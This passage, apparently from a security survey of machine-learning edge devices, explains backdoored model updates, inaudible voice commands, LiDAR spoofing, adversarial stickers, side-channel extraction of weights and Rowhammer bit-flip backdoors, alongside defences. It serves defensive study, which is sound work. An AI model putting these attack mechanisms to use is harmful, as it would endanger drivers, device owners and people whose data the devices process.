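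The updatable flag did not make the models easier to attack. When Agyemang and colleagues corrupted the files that describe how to retrain these models, the predictions stayed the same, because the system doesn't read those files when it uses the model. They also assume that Apple's delivery channels are trustworthy, so their study provides no evidence that Apple's updates lack signatures.

A check each time the system loads a model would still be useful, because it would have caught the altered weights unless the intruder could disable it too. The check has to run just before the model is used, since an attacker may change the model between verification and execution (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025, *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*). They worry about models of 100 gigabytes, which can take minutes to hash. A camera's model of a few megabytes would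 take far less time.

### Does signing close this stage?

Signing prevents nearly all tampering with an update between the maker and the camera, if the camera also checks the version, expiry date and key. An attacker on the radio link can then do little more than block updates. In the formula for expected harm, these checks reduce *p*, the chance of access, for anyone who attacks after the maker has signed.

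A signature does not protect against someone who tampers with the model before it is signed, for example through a compromised quantisation tool, because the maker then signs the backdoored model itself. Spoczynski and Melara list compromised registries, build systems, software libraries and training data among the gaps in current protections. They also note that each fine-tuning or quantisation step creates a new file that needs a new signature.

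A maker can extend its provenance records from footage to models by signing a record at each step that links the hash of the input file to the hash of the output file. This record would be accurate even if the converter had been tampered with, because the converter did produce that output from that input. To detect the tampering, the maker would have to repeat the conversion with separately obtained software and compare the results.

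### Releasing an update in stages

No check before release catches every fault, so a careful maker sends a new model to a few cameras first. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 cameras receive it for a week, each sees about 2,000 vehicles a day, and the new model misses 5% of them. Each camera's daily count would then drop by about 100. If the daily count at a single camera typically varies by 200, the average over 100 cameras varies by only about 20, provided that they vary independently. The drop is five times that variation, and comparing these cameras with the other 9,900 would remove the effects of weather and holidays. The maker could stop the release with only 1% of the fleet affected.

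A backdoor with a rare trigger would almost certainly go undetected in the week-long trial on 100 cameras. If each camera receives one triggering input per thousand days, the 100 cameras would together receive an average of 0.7 during the week and make about 0.6 wrong decisions among 1.4 million passing vehicles. An attacker who controls the trigger could also wait until the release reaches every camera before using it.

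Staged release is weak against an attacker who controls the update server if that server decides which cameras are in the first group. The attacker could send a bad model to the whole fleet at once, or only to the cameras on one street. Signed instructions, such as those from Uptane's director, make this harder as long as the director's key is not on the same server.

### Rollback as recovery

The fastest way for a maker to remove a bad model is through the same update channel that spread it. A maker that discovers a backdoor in version 8 will usually want to return to version 7, but the version counter blocks downgrades. The maker can instead put the version 7 weights in a new package, number it 9 and sign it. The cameras accept it as an upgrade, and an outsider still can't reinstall old packages.

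*Threat Modeling for Enhancing Security of IoT Audio Classification Devices* (Benlloch-Lopez, Viel-Vazquez and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for networked microphones that accept only signed models with rollback protection. The server can also order the devices to return to an earlier trusted version. The paper presents only a design and a plan for testing it, so it doesn't show how quickly a real fleet would recover.

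Recovery time, which determines *T* in the formula, includes the time to notice the problem, prepare a clean package and reach every camera. If 200 cameras lose their connection after installing the common-object backdoor and stay offline for 30 days, they will make another 0.9 × 200 × 1 × 30 = 5,400 wrong decisions while the rest of the fleet is clean. The maker also needs a trustworthy version to return to. If the backdoor came from poisoned footage that was already in the archive a year ago, version 7 may contain it too.

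Recovery is hardest when an attacker has stolen a signing key. The attacker can give a malicious package the highest sequence number the cameras can store, and they will then reject every genuine update as too old. The manufacturer has to use its root key to revoke the stolen key and reset the counter, which it can do only if it built that function into the cameras before selling them. If the attacker has also replaced a camera's loader, the camera may report that it has installed the clean model while still running the malicious one. A technician then has to go to the camera and reinstall the software by hand.

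## Inference: how far attacks through sensors and radio reach

An attacker who can't get past the signature check on an update may still be able to deceive the device's sensors, so that the camera runs a clean model on false or misleading readings. Cherappa and colleagues expect such attacks to affect only a device's immediate surroundings, and most published experiments test attacks on one device at a time. But some effects outlast the signal that caused them, and some attacks can reach many devices. Much of the evidence comes from cars, robots and voice assistants, which use kinds of sensors that a pole-mounted camera lacks.

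A device's decision depends on a sensor *s* and a model *f*:

$$\text{decision}=f\big(s(x)\big)$$

where *x* is the real scene. *Sensor spoofing* corrupts *s(x)*. If a car's laser scanner reports a wall on an empty road, even a perfect model will brake. A printed patch on a stop sign works differently, because the camera records the patch faithfully and the model misreads it, which makes the patch an adversarial example. Better training may help against the patch, but it can't restore a pedestrian who is missing from the sensor's readings.

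### Silent commands to microphones

A microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, which an amplifier then strengthens. Ideally the amplifier would multiply the voltage by a constant, but real ones also add a little of its square:

$$v_{\text{out}}=a_1 v_{\text{in}}+a_2 v_{\text{in}}^2$$

Suppose an attacker plays a tone too high for people to hear and varies its strength with recorded speech *m(t)*, so that the input is (1 + *m(t)*) cos(2π*ft*). Besides ultrasound, the squared term then contains

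$$\frac{a_2}{2}\big(1+2m(t)+m(t)^2\big)$$

The 2*m(t)* term is the recorded speech at its normal pitch. It forms inside the device, so nobody in the room hears it, and software that filters out ultrasound runs too late to remove it. The speech model correctly transcribes a command that nobody spoke.

*A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (Ning, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a device for this attack that fits in a carry bag. It combines a small computer, amplifiers and loudspeakers with a 3D-printed structure that strengthens the ultrasound and filters out audible leakage. At 8.85 metres, its commands succeeded an average of 76% of the time across five voice assistants. Earlier portable devices reached at most 3 metres. A bulkier system with 40 speakers and external power reached 19.8 metres against one iPhone model but only 10 metres against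 another, so the range depends heavily on the target.

The device sends each command five times. If the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.24⁵), but all five share the same room, phone and obstacles, so the real figure is probably lower. The researchers also assume that the phone is idle, that nobody is looking at it, and that the attacker can imitate the owner's voice.

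According to *SUAD* (2025), a laser whose brightness follows recorded speech has carried commands up to 110 metres, while attacks that use magnetic fields work at less than 6 centimetres. The laser has to hit the microphone, so a wall or a closed curtain would stop it.

Software defences are hard to add to smart speakers because manufacturers restrict access to the audio. *MetaGuardian* (Ning, Wang and Tang, 2025) instead filters the input with a small plastic cover over the microphone. Its chambers absorb sound between 16 and 40 kHz, another structure distorts frequencies that adversarial audio relies on, and the opaque material blocks lasers. In controlled tests on nine devices, the cover stopped every tested case of three ultrasonic and five adversarial-audio attacks within the attacks' reported ranges. It needs no power or software, but someone has to fit one to each device.

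### False echoes in LiDAR

LiDAR, the laser scanner on many self-driving cars and robots, measures distance by timing echoes. It fires pulses in many directions and calculates

$$d=\frac{ct}{2}$$

where *c* is the speed of light and *t* the time until the echo returns. An echo after 200 nanoseconds means an object 30 metres away. If an attacker's pulse arrives after 67 nanoseconds, the LiDAR reports a point at 10 metres. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes an early attack that replayed the LiDAR's own pulses and could only create points farther away than the attacker. A later one could also create closer points.

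To inject a phantom object, an attacker has to predict where the LiDAR will fire next, and many newer sensors randomise their timing to prevent this. A cruder attack hides a real object by firing so many pulses that false returns drown out the real ones and scatter the points at random. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) reports that software cannot tell these points from real ones if it sees only the finished set of points. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark that simulates such attacks, notes that the attacker doesn't need a copy of the machine-learning model.

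Until recently, researchers had tested LiDAR spoofing at no more than 15 metres and mostly on stationary targets. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, NDSS 2025) extended the tests to 110 metres and to targets moving at 60 km/h. The attack system finds the LiDAR by the infrared light it emits, and a motor keeps the lasers pointed at it. The system cost $2,300, plus $11,400 for laboratory equipment and a laptop.

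They tested it on a flat, straight private road. As a car with a LiDAR on its roof approached at 60 km/h, the attack hid a pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. That is roughly the braking distance at this speed, not counting reaction time. The car covers the 50 metres before that point in three seconds, so the attacker doesn't have to hold the beam on it for long.

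No self-driving software controlled the car in that test. In a separate test, the open-source driving program Autoware drove a vehicle into an inflatable car at 5 km/h because the attack had hidden it. When driving at 15 km/h, Autoware also stopped in front of a phantom wall and stayed there until the attack ended. Sato and colleagues expect similar results at higher speeds, but their test site was too small to check this.

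Some newer LiDARs send pulses in pairs and accept only echoes with the right gap between them, a protection called *pulse fingerprinting*. An attacker who fires fast enough can match the gap by chance, with a probability that Sato and colleagues give as

$$\min\!\left(1,\frac{T_{\text{tolerance}}}{T_{\text{attack}}}\right)$$

If the LiDAR tolerates a timing error of 50 nanoseconds and the attacker's pulses come every 500 nanoseconds, each attempt has a 10% chance of falling within that tolerance. Firing that fast overheats the laser, so the attacker fires only while the LiDAR is scanning the object to be hidden. In stationary tests, this removed 96% of the points from one fingerprinting LiDAR and all of them from another.

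The road results for the second of these LiDARs are harder to interpret. At 60 km/h and 20 to 30 metres, the attack's success rate was 50%, but the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time without any attack. If the success rate is just the share of missed detections, the attack had no measurable effect at that distance. The evidence is much clearer at 50 to 70 metres, where the detector always found the pedestrian without the attack and never with it.

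### Making a robot lose its position

Many robots also use LiDAR to work out where they are. The software compares each scan with the previous one to estimate how far the robot has moved. If an attacker injects a false wall that recedes a little between scans, the software may calculate that the robot has moved away from it. The software discards the false wall as an error if the wall moves too far at once.

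*SLAMSpoof* (2025) reported the first such attack on a moving robot outside simulation. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) then made the attack work in places with many walls and corners, where earlier versions mostly failed because the real surroundings outweighed the false ones. The paper counted an attack as successful if it shifted the estimated position by at least 3 metres. In simulation, the new attack's success rate averaged 87%, compared with 23% for a false wall that stayed at a fixed distance.

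In a real indoor test, the attack's success rate was nearly 100% with three positioning programs. However, the researchers calculated this figure by processing each recording 100 times with different random settings, so it is weak evidence of how often a new physical attempt would succeed. They also used a LiDAR with a predictable scan pattern and expect the attack to be weaker against newer LiDAR models.

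### Cameras and motion sensors

Many digital cameras read an image row by row instead of all at once. If the camera takes 20 milliseconds to read 1,000 rows and a lamp flickers 500 times a second, the picture contains ten bright and ten dark stripes, although people see steady light. Gupta and Passerone describe GhostStripe, an attack that uses flickering LEDs to make a camera misread traffic signs. Strong light and lasers can also distort a picture, but they work less well on nearby objects, which cover more pixels and show more detail.

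A phone or drone measures its own motion with tiny masses on springs. Sound at the right pitch makes a mass vibrate, and the sensor registers movement that never happened. Sampling can make this worse, because a sensor read 100 times a second will record a vibration of 101 cycles a second as a slow swing of one cycle a second, which looks like real motion. Drones are especially exposed because they use these readings to stay level. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of 121 papers, judge these attacks difficult in practice because the sound source must be close and well aligned, and background noise or the sensor's mounting can spoil the effect. Some flight controllers also carry several motion sensors that resonate at different pitches, so one sound does not disturb them all.

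Sound can also interfere with a camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture. Zhang, Luo and colleagues cite an attack that combines this sound with a printed patch. The patch alone does nothing, so the attacker can leave it in place and choose when it takes effect.

### Printed patterns and commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical adversarial attack on a commercial recognition system. In a broader test, Wang, Xie and colleagues reproduced three published attacks and tried them on four commercial cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years (*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, 2024, also presented at NDSS in 2025). The attacks use stickers to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign from a car's recognition system. The researchers had no access to the cars' recognition models,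 so they designed the stickers using publicly available models.

Wang and colleagues tested 30 combinations of attack, design model, car and sign, and 28 failed every time. The other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car, worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The tests took place in sunshine at 5 mph, so the results don't cover rain, darkness or normal driving speeds. An attacker with a copy of the car's own model might succeed much more often.

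Three of the four cars also remembered signs. When the researchers showed a sign for one second and then removed it, these cars still remembered it 60 seconds later, the longest interval tested, and forgot it only after driving past the spot. This makes hiding a sign harder, because one correct reading is enough for the car to remember it. Suppose a car has *n* independent chances to read a sign and an attack works on each with probability *q*. The chances of hiding a real sign and of creating a false one are then

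$$P_{\text{hide}}=q^{\,n},\qquad P_{\text{create}}=1-(1-q)^n$$

Over 20 readings, an attack that hides the sign in 90% of individual readings hides it throughout only 12% of approaches, while an attack that creates a false sign in just 10% of readings succeeds at least once on 88% of approaches. Consecutive readings are not independent, as this calculation assumes, but it shows why single-frame success rates can overstate or understate how often an attack succeeds. When Wang and colleagues allowed for memory, the success rates of some published hiding attacks fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew the model.

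### Radio as an input

A radio receiver is also a sensor. In satellite navigation spoofing, an attacker transmits fake satellite signals, gradually makes them stronger than the real ones, and then shifts the position the receiver calculates. Radar spoofing imitates the victim's own radar waves to create, move or hide objects. Zhang, Luo and colleagues note that navigation spoofing is often accurate only to within metres, and that radar attacks weaken with distance.

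Some devices use machine learning to interpret the radio signal itself, for instance to identify the type of transmission. An attacker can add a small perturbation *δ* to the original signal *x*, much as a sticker alters a picture. The receiver gets

$$r=h_s x+h_a\delta+n$$

where *n* is noise, and *h_s* and *h_a* describe how the two signals change on their way to the receiver. The perturbation has to fool the model after its journey, so the attacker needs to know or guess *h_a*.

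Distance weakens the attacker's signal. In open space, a receiver ten times farther away gets only 1% of the power. For a finely tuned perturbation, timing matters even more. At 2.4 GHz, a common Wi-Fi frequency, the wavelength is about 12.5 centimetres. If the signal travels 6 centimetres farther than planned, the wave arrives almost inverted and may push the model away from the answer the attacker wants. Reflections from walls and vehicles add copies of the signal with different delays. An attacker can design a perturbation that tolerates many such changes, but it will usually need more power and be easier to notice.

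Wi-Fi sensing depends on the radio path even more directly. A person who walks or falls in a room changes how signals reflect, and the model infers the movement from those changes. A perturbation made for one room may fail in another, or after someone moves a cupboard. Experiments that add perturbations to stored recordings leave out *h_a*, so they probably overstate what an attacker with a transmitter could do.

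### Draining time and battery

An attacker may want to slow a device down without changing its answers. Many object detectors propose a large number of boxes, then compare them to remove duplicates. Comparing every pair among 100 boxes takes 4,950 comparisons, while 10,000 boxes take about 50 million. An attacker who fills a scene with patterns that vaguely resemble objects can make one frame require far more computation than another of the same size.

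Zhang, Luo and colleagues cite attacks on cameras and LiDAR that caused delays of more than 8 seconds in some cases. A car at 60 km/h travels 133 metres in 8 seconds. In their own test on recorded driving data, delaying the LiDAR by one second made a detector that combines camera and LiDAR miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead. They added the delay in software, so the test doesn't measure how easily an attacker could cause one. The camera attack also requires a projector and dark surroundings.

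Extra computation can cause a longer failure in a battery-powered device by draining the battery. For example, a sensor with a 10 watt-hour battery that uses 5 milliwatts while waiting for an event would last about 83 days. If each false alarm wakes the processor for 10 seconds at 1 watt, 3,600 false alarms would empty the battery, and an attacker who triggered one every ten seconds would need about ten hours. Limiting how often the device can wake would prevent this, but could also make it miss real events.

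### Effects that outlast the signal

Most of these attacks stop working when the attacker switches off the laser or loudspeaker, or when someone removes the sticker. The others keep having an effect because of what the device stored or did during the attack.

| Attack | What remains afterwards | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR spoofing of a robot's position | The accumulated position error | Restarting the positioning software |
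| False traffic sign | The sign in the car's memory | Driving past the place where it appeared |
| Battery drain | A device that doesn't work | Recharging or replacing the battery |
| Silent voice command | A completed action, such as a payment | Reversing the action, if possible |

Unless the maker reuses deceived inputs as training data, *T* in the formula for expected harm usually ranges from seconds to days.

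### When one attack reaches many devices

One adversarial pattern can work against many devices because they run the same model. The two stickers that fooled one car in every run would presumably fool other cars of that model with the same software, though Wang and colleagues don't report testing this. Most stickers failed on the other cars, which suggests that an attacker can't count on a pattern working across manufacturers. Gupta and Passerone cite a pattern that misled seven models for three-dimensional scenes, but the results come from datasets. In *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) say in general terms that changes to the physical environment can remain effective across models and even software updates, but they give no measured rate.

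Someone has to carry a pattern past each street camera, whereas one sticker on a stop sign can affect many cars as they drive past. Suppose 10,000 cars pass the sign each day, 2% of them have a vulnerable recognition system, and the sticker stays up for three days. If the attacker has a 50% chance of placing it unnoticed and it works on half of the vulnerable cars, the expected number of wrong decisions is 0.5 × 0.5 × 200 × 3 = 150, compared with 60 in the earlier illustration of an attack on one device. The attacker can therefore reach hundreds of devices without touching any of them, although most drivers would still see the sign themselves.

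A broadcast can reach every suitable receiver in range. False navigation signals aren't limited to one car, and adversarial audio hidden in a song could affect many voice assistants if a radio station played it. A laser has to track its target, so it can attack only one LiDAR at a time unless the attacker brings more equipment. The physical tests by Ning, He and colleagues and by Sato and colleagues each targeted a single device, so they didn't measure how many devices one attack can reach.

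A false detection can also spread through shared data. Zhang, Luo and colleagues cite research in which one roadside flashlight or printed patch corrupted the map that a vehicle was building as it drove. If the vehicle uploads that map and others download it, the error may reach cars that were never near the flashlight or patch and remain until someone corrects the map. The cited result covers only the map-building step, and the survey excludes network attacks on connected vehicles, so it can't show how often such errors have spread between vehicles outside simulation.

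Sharing can also expose an attack. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes comparing scans from neighbouring vehicles, because a spoofer can typically attack only one at a time. Whether this prevents harm depends on how the cars combine their reports. If three cars share data and accept any object that one of them reports, a phantom seen by one will affect all three. If they require two reports, they will reject the phantom, but they may also ignore a real child whom only one car can see.

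### Comparing sensors

A car with both a camera and LiDAR may still detect an object that an attacker has hidden from one of them. Combining sensors in this way, called *sensor fusion*, is a promising defence, but Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that only four of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning had been tested against it. The success rates reported for the other 55 may therefore be too high for vehicles that combine sensors.

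Sensor fusion does not stop every attack either. Researchers have built physical objects that fool a camera and LiDAR together, and have altered LiDAR data so that it still agreed with the camera image. Sato and colleagues add that current self-driving vehicles rely heavily on LiDAR, so a false LiDAR reading may outweigh a correct camera image. The software also has to choose which sensor to use when two disagree. Sato and colleagues suggest that the vehicle slow down, which is safer than driving into a hidden car but still lets an attacker disrupt traffic.

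Nagata and colleagues' defence compares the position calculated from LiDAR with one from motion sensors, which a laser doesn't affect. When the two diverge, it switches to the motion sensors, then restarts the LiDAR positioning after the attack. In simulation, it caught 97% of what it should have (recall), and 96% of its alarms were correct (precision).

These figures would be worse in ordinary use, where attacks are rare. If half of the test moments were under attack, a precision of 0.96 implies false alarms in about 4% of normal moments. At the same false-alarm rate, with one moment in 1,000 under attack, only about 2% of alarms would be correct. The researchers say good settings are difficult to choose when the route is unknown in advance.

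### Filtering and checks over time

Filtering works best when an attack leaves a recognisable trace. *MirrorGuard* (2026) describes a filter for attacks that use a mirror to make the LiDAR's own pulses create a phantom vehicle. In nine real recordings, the filter removed 96.31% of the phantom's points and kept 99.99% of the 22.9 million others, wrongly deleting roughly 2,300. Autoware's tracking software placed the phantom in the car's path in 41 of 85 scans without the filter and in one with it. The nine recordings don't cover every road or mirror, and the filter is specific to this attack.

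Jamming leaves a defense with less data because the real points are gone. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* tries to recover them from the LiDAR's raw signal, but Nagata and colleagues note that most commercial LiDARs don't give software access to that signal. Detecting the attack is easier than recovering the points, since jammed points form an unusually random pattern.

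A pole-mounted camera usually has no second sensor to compare with, and its battery limits how much extra checking it can do. But because its view is fixed, it can flag detections that appear or disappear without a plausible path, since a real vehicle has to enter the picture from somewhere and can't vanish in the middle of the road. This check would catch a pattern that works in only some frames, but would miss one that hides a vehicle the whole time it is in view.

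## Device capture: when one unit exposes the whole fleet

A laser or a sticker acts on a camera from outside, but someone who steals the camera can also open it, copy what it stores and measure its chip while it runs. Cherappa and colleagues count weights stolen this way as the loss of one artefact, but every other camera in the fleet runs the same weights and may trust the same keys. The damage to the fleet depends on what the thief can extract from the stolen device and how much of it the other devices share.

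### Four kinds of attacker

Oesch and colleagues distinguish four attackers by their access. The last column applies their scheme to the street camera.

| Profile | Access | What the attacker may obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Query access | Chooses what the sensor receives and sees the outputs the device normally exposes | An imitation of the model, trained on its answers |
| Software control | Controls an application, the operating system or a driver | Model files, keys and weights that ordinary software can read |
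| Device capture | Holds the device, reads its storage, uses debug interfaces, measures power and emissions, and tries simple fault injection | Firmware, stored weights, and secrets that leak through side channels |
| Laboratory access | Can also open the chip's package and place probes on its circuits | Possibly secrets that never leave the chip |

The attacker profiles can't be strictly ranked by capability. An attacker can cause some hardware faults with software alone, and a thief who holds the camera does not automatically control its trusted execution environment. Oesch and colleagues also want every security claim to state the attacker's budget in queries or measurements, time, equipment and captured devices.

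### Copying, debugging and querying

The easiest way to steal a model is to copy its file. Encrypting the file protects the model only until the device runs it. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind Your Boundaries* that the weights are then in working memory, where someone who controls the device can copy them.

On a microcontroller, the model's weights are part of the firmware. The manufacturer usually locks the debug port that engineers used to read and write the firmware during development. A thief may bypass the lock with a power glitch, a very short drop in voltage that can make the chip skip an instruction. If the chip skips the check that keeps the port closed, the thief can read out the firmware, including the weights.

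Queries can be enough when the attacker sees the model's scores. The simplest model computes

$$z=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_nx_n+b$$

In a linear model with *n* inputs, setting every input to zero reveals the bias, *b*. Setting one input to 1 and the rest to zero reveals that input's weight plus *b*, so *n* + 1 queries recover the whole model. Neural networks are much harder to recover this way, so a thief usually trains an imitation on their outputs instead. The street camera sends its detections to the maker's cloud, so a passer-by can't collect them, but someone with a captured unit might be able to.

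### Reading a model from a chip's emissions

A thief who can't copy the model file can try to work out the model from side channels. He first needs its architecture, meaning the type, size and order of its layers, and then its weights.

In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) recovered the architectures of neural networks running on Google's Edge TPU, a chip for small devices. They removed the fan and heat sink from a development board and recorded the chip's electromagnetic emissions during inference. To identify each layer, they ran candidate layers on the same hardware and looked for the closest match among 5,530 possible configurations. Each layer took about three hours, so the 63 layers of MobileNet V2 would take about eight days.

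Across 18 models, the method was 99.91% accurate on average. A typical mistake was to identify a layer of 965 nodes as one of 963. These figures cover only the architecture, and the attack did not recover any weights. The attacker must also be able to guess how branching layers connect and to run his own models on the device, which a development board allows but a locked camera may not.

Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, extracted weights from two NVIDIA Jetson boards, small computers common in robots and smart cameras. A convolution, the main operation in many image models, multiplies inputs by weights and adds the products one after another:

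$$s_j=s_{j-1}+w_jx_j$$

The attacker knows the inputs *x*, and the sum starts at zero. For each possible value of the first weight, the attacker calculates the sums it would produce and counts the 1s in their binary form. The chip's emissions vary slightly with that count, so over many recordings the correct guess matches the measurements best. The attacker then knows the first sum and can move on to the second weight.

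Testing one weight at a time makes the search feasible. A filter with nine 8-bit weights has 256⁹, or about 5 × 10²¹, possible settings, but this method takes only 9 × 256 = 2,304 guesses.

Horvath and colleagues extracted 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of an image classifier on the Jetson Nano after ten days of recording. On the newer Orin Nano, they extracted 316 parameters from the first layer after one day of recording. In later layers of the Orin's 8-bit model, the chip combines four products at once, so an attacker would have to guess four weights together, from 4.3 billion possible combinations.

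Once the recordings are ready, each weight takes five or six minutes to compute. At six minutes each, five million weights would take one processor about 57 years, or 1,000 processors about three weeks. Horvath and colleagues say they lacked the means to extract the full model, but that a well-funded company or state would have them. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advises users to prevent physical access, which is difficult when a camera is mounted on a public pole.

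### What a captured device reveals about people

A stolen model can also leak information about its training data. Models tend to be more confident on examples they trained on, and *membership inference* uses this to guess whether a particular record was in the training set. This matters little if the record is a picture of a van, but if a wearable's model was trained on patients with a certain heart condition, it could reveal that a named person has that condition.

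The device's current inputs may leak too. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues use the Edge TPU's emissions to recover the data it is processing. They note that such devices often handle biometric features or medical images. This leak affects only the people whose data that device handles, whereas a leak of training data can affect people who have never been near the device.

### Changing one bit in memory

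Some attackers can alter a model without permission to write to it. A computer's main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, and repeatedly reading certain rows can disturb neighbouring rows enough to flip their bits, an effect known as *Rowhammer*. The attacker must be able to run a program on the device but doesn't need to capture it physically.

Flipping the top bit of a weight stored as a signed 8-bit integer can change it greatly, for example from 5 to −123. To create a backdoor, an attacker can enlarge a weight that connects one neuron to the answer he wants, then design a trigger that strongly activates that neuron. If ordinary pictures barely activate the neuron, the model's accuracy on them hardly changes.

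In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021), Tol, Islam and colleagues planted the first such backdoor on real hardware. They flipped ten of the 2.2 million bits in a small image classifier, and the backdoor succeeded 92% of the time. Two later attacks needed only one bit flip. Li, Meng and colleagues backdoored full-precision models in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (2025). Li et al. backdoored quantised models in *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025), with an average success rate of 98.9% and no average loss of accuracy.

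A bit-flip attack is hard to repeat on a second device because the bits that flip differ from one memory chip to the next. *ROBBIN* (2026) criticises earlier work for assuming that an attacker can flip any bit, and for reporting one favourable outcome on one device. Accidentally flipping the wrong bits can also ruin the model. In *BridgeHammer* (2026), the attacker first maps which bits of a particular chip flip reliably, then builds the backdoor from those bits. Attacking a fleet of 10,000 cameras this way would require a separate map and a different backdoor for each camera.

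Rowhammer changes the weights in working memory but leaves the stored file unchanged, so checking the file's signature doesn't reveal the backdoor. A restart that reloads the file should remove the backdoor, unless some program has saved the altered weights. If a camera restarts every week, the backdoor then lasts at most seven days unless the attacker repeats the attack. Overwriting the model file is easier and has a more lasting effect, so Rowhammer is mainly useful against devices that protect the file well.

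### One stolen copy, many targets

The argument for putting the device first depends on a thief being able to tune attacks offline. Without a copy of the model, an attacker gets one attempt each time he drives past a live camera, and he may not find out whether it worked. A picture that fools one camera will also fool every identical camera that receives exactly the same picture.

Adding randomness to the model hardly helps. Zhang and colleagues tested attacks between devices on a network with random layers, which gives slightly different results each time it processes the same picture. The network blocked at most 5.19% of attacks on the first attempt and only 0.78% when the attacker had ten attempts.

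Attackers who don't have the target's model do much worse. Wang and colleagues found that most of their traffic-sign stickers failed on commercial cars. This result is only roughly comparable with attacks on digital images, because the stickers had to work in the street. Cameras in a real fleet also differ in angle, lens and lighting, so a pattern that works on one device may fail on another with identical model weights.

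Researchers working on defences have mostly ignored this problem. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, which reviews 71 works published up to 2025, reports that half of the defence papers address model theft and none address adversarial attacks, although about a third of the attack papers do.

### The smart-lamp worm

The clearest example of one device endangering many others is an attack on Philips Hue smart lamps, though it involves no machine learning. The lamps receive commands and firmware updates over ZigBee, a short-range radio standard. *IoT Goes Nuclear*, by Ronen, O'Flynn and colleagues, showed how an infected lamp could pass malicious firmware to its neighbours, which would pass it on in turn.

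All lamps of the same model used the same key to decrypt and check each update. The chip's settings prevented anyone from reading the key directly, so the researchers measured the chip's power use while it checked altered update files. As with the weights on the Jetson boards, they could guess the key in small pieces. Guessing a 16-byte key one byte at a time takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, compared with 2¹²⁸ for the whole key. They recovered the key within a few days, with equipment costing a few hundred dollars, and could then make updates that any lamp of that model would accept.

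Ronen and colleagues also needed a way to reach other people's lamps. A lamp was supposed to obey a reset command only from a transmitter within about a metre, but a programming error let them bypass the distance check. They took over lamps from a parked car about 50 metres away. They then flew a drone towards an office building where they had installed five lamps. The lamps began to react when the drone was 350 metres away, and they flashed SOS in Morse code as it hovered outside.

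Whether such a worm dies out or crosses a city depends on how densely people have installed the lamps. For *N* lamps at random places in a city of area *A*, where each lamp can infect others within a distance *D*, the threshold is about

$$N=\frac{1.128\,A}{\pi\,(D/2)^2}$$

Paris covers about 105 square kilometres. With a range of 100 metres, the threshold is about 15,000 lamps, and Ronen and colleagues thought the city almost certainly had more than that. But the threshold is inversely proportional to the square of the range. Philips engineers told them the range in a dense city could be less than 30 metres, and at 30 metres the threshold rises to about 168,000 lamps.

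The worm's malicious firmware could also block all later updates, which would make the infection permanent. Owners would then have to throw the lamps away, and a new lamp with vulnerable firmware could become infected as soon as someone switched it on.

Ronen and colleagues tested the takeover and the malicious update separately, on their own lamps, and never assembled a working worm. They told Philips about the takeover flaw in July 2016, and in October the company released an update that cut the infection range to a metre or less. At one metre, the formula gives a threshold of about 150 million lamps for Paris.

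If the street cameras all checked updates with the same secret key, a thief could use the key from one stolen camera to sign a backdoored model for all 10,000. The thief would still need a way to deliver the model, but the attack would reach as many cameras and last as long as one on the maker's build server. This is the strongest reason to doubt that attacks on a device stay local.

A fairly cheap remedy is to give each lamp its own key, so that an infected lamp could not prepare an update that its neighbour would accept. Ronen and colleagues say that the ZigBee update standard already supports this and that the maker only has to add support on its server. The maker would then have to prepare a separate version of each update for every lamp. Public-key signatures avoid that work, because all the lamps can safely receive the same file. Ronen and colleagues considered protection against power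 measurements too expensive for such cheap products, and preferred to ensure that one leaked key would not endanger every lamp.

### Trusted execution environments and attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects a model from an attacker who controls the operating system. According to Oesch and colleagues, it is most useful for deciding whether the device should receive the model at all. The device first proves to the maker's server that it is running approved software, a process called *remote attestation*. The server sends the key that decrypts the model only after this check succeeds.

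Most TEEs on edge devices have little secure memory, so designers often put only part of the model inside. DarkneTZ protects selected layers, which reduces the risk of membership inference but leaves the other layers exposed. The TEESlice paper showed that an attacker who knows which public model the maker started from can use it to get around this partial protection. It recommends separating the public and private parts of the model before training. Slalom sends the heavy calculations to an ordinary accelerator and checks the results, which can detect wrong answers but leaves the weights exposed to the accelerator.

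A TEE can also fail against physical attacks. The CLKSCREW and Plundervolt attacks broke well-known TEEs by misusing the processor's power controls to cause errors. Isolation does not help against adversarial examples, because a picture designed to fool a model can do so even if the model is perfectly protected.

Attestation shows only what the device was running when it was checked, and a check of the main processor does not cover a separate accelerator. The maker can also send test pictures with known answers, but a compromised camera may recognise them and return the correct answers.

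The maker must also decide what to do with a camera that fails its daily check. If 0.1% of uncompromised cameras fail each day because of a bad connection, a fleet of 10,000 will produce ten false alarms a day. Switching those cameras off would disable working devices, as an attacker might, and switching off a heart monitor could be dangerous.

### Hiding the weights from a probe

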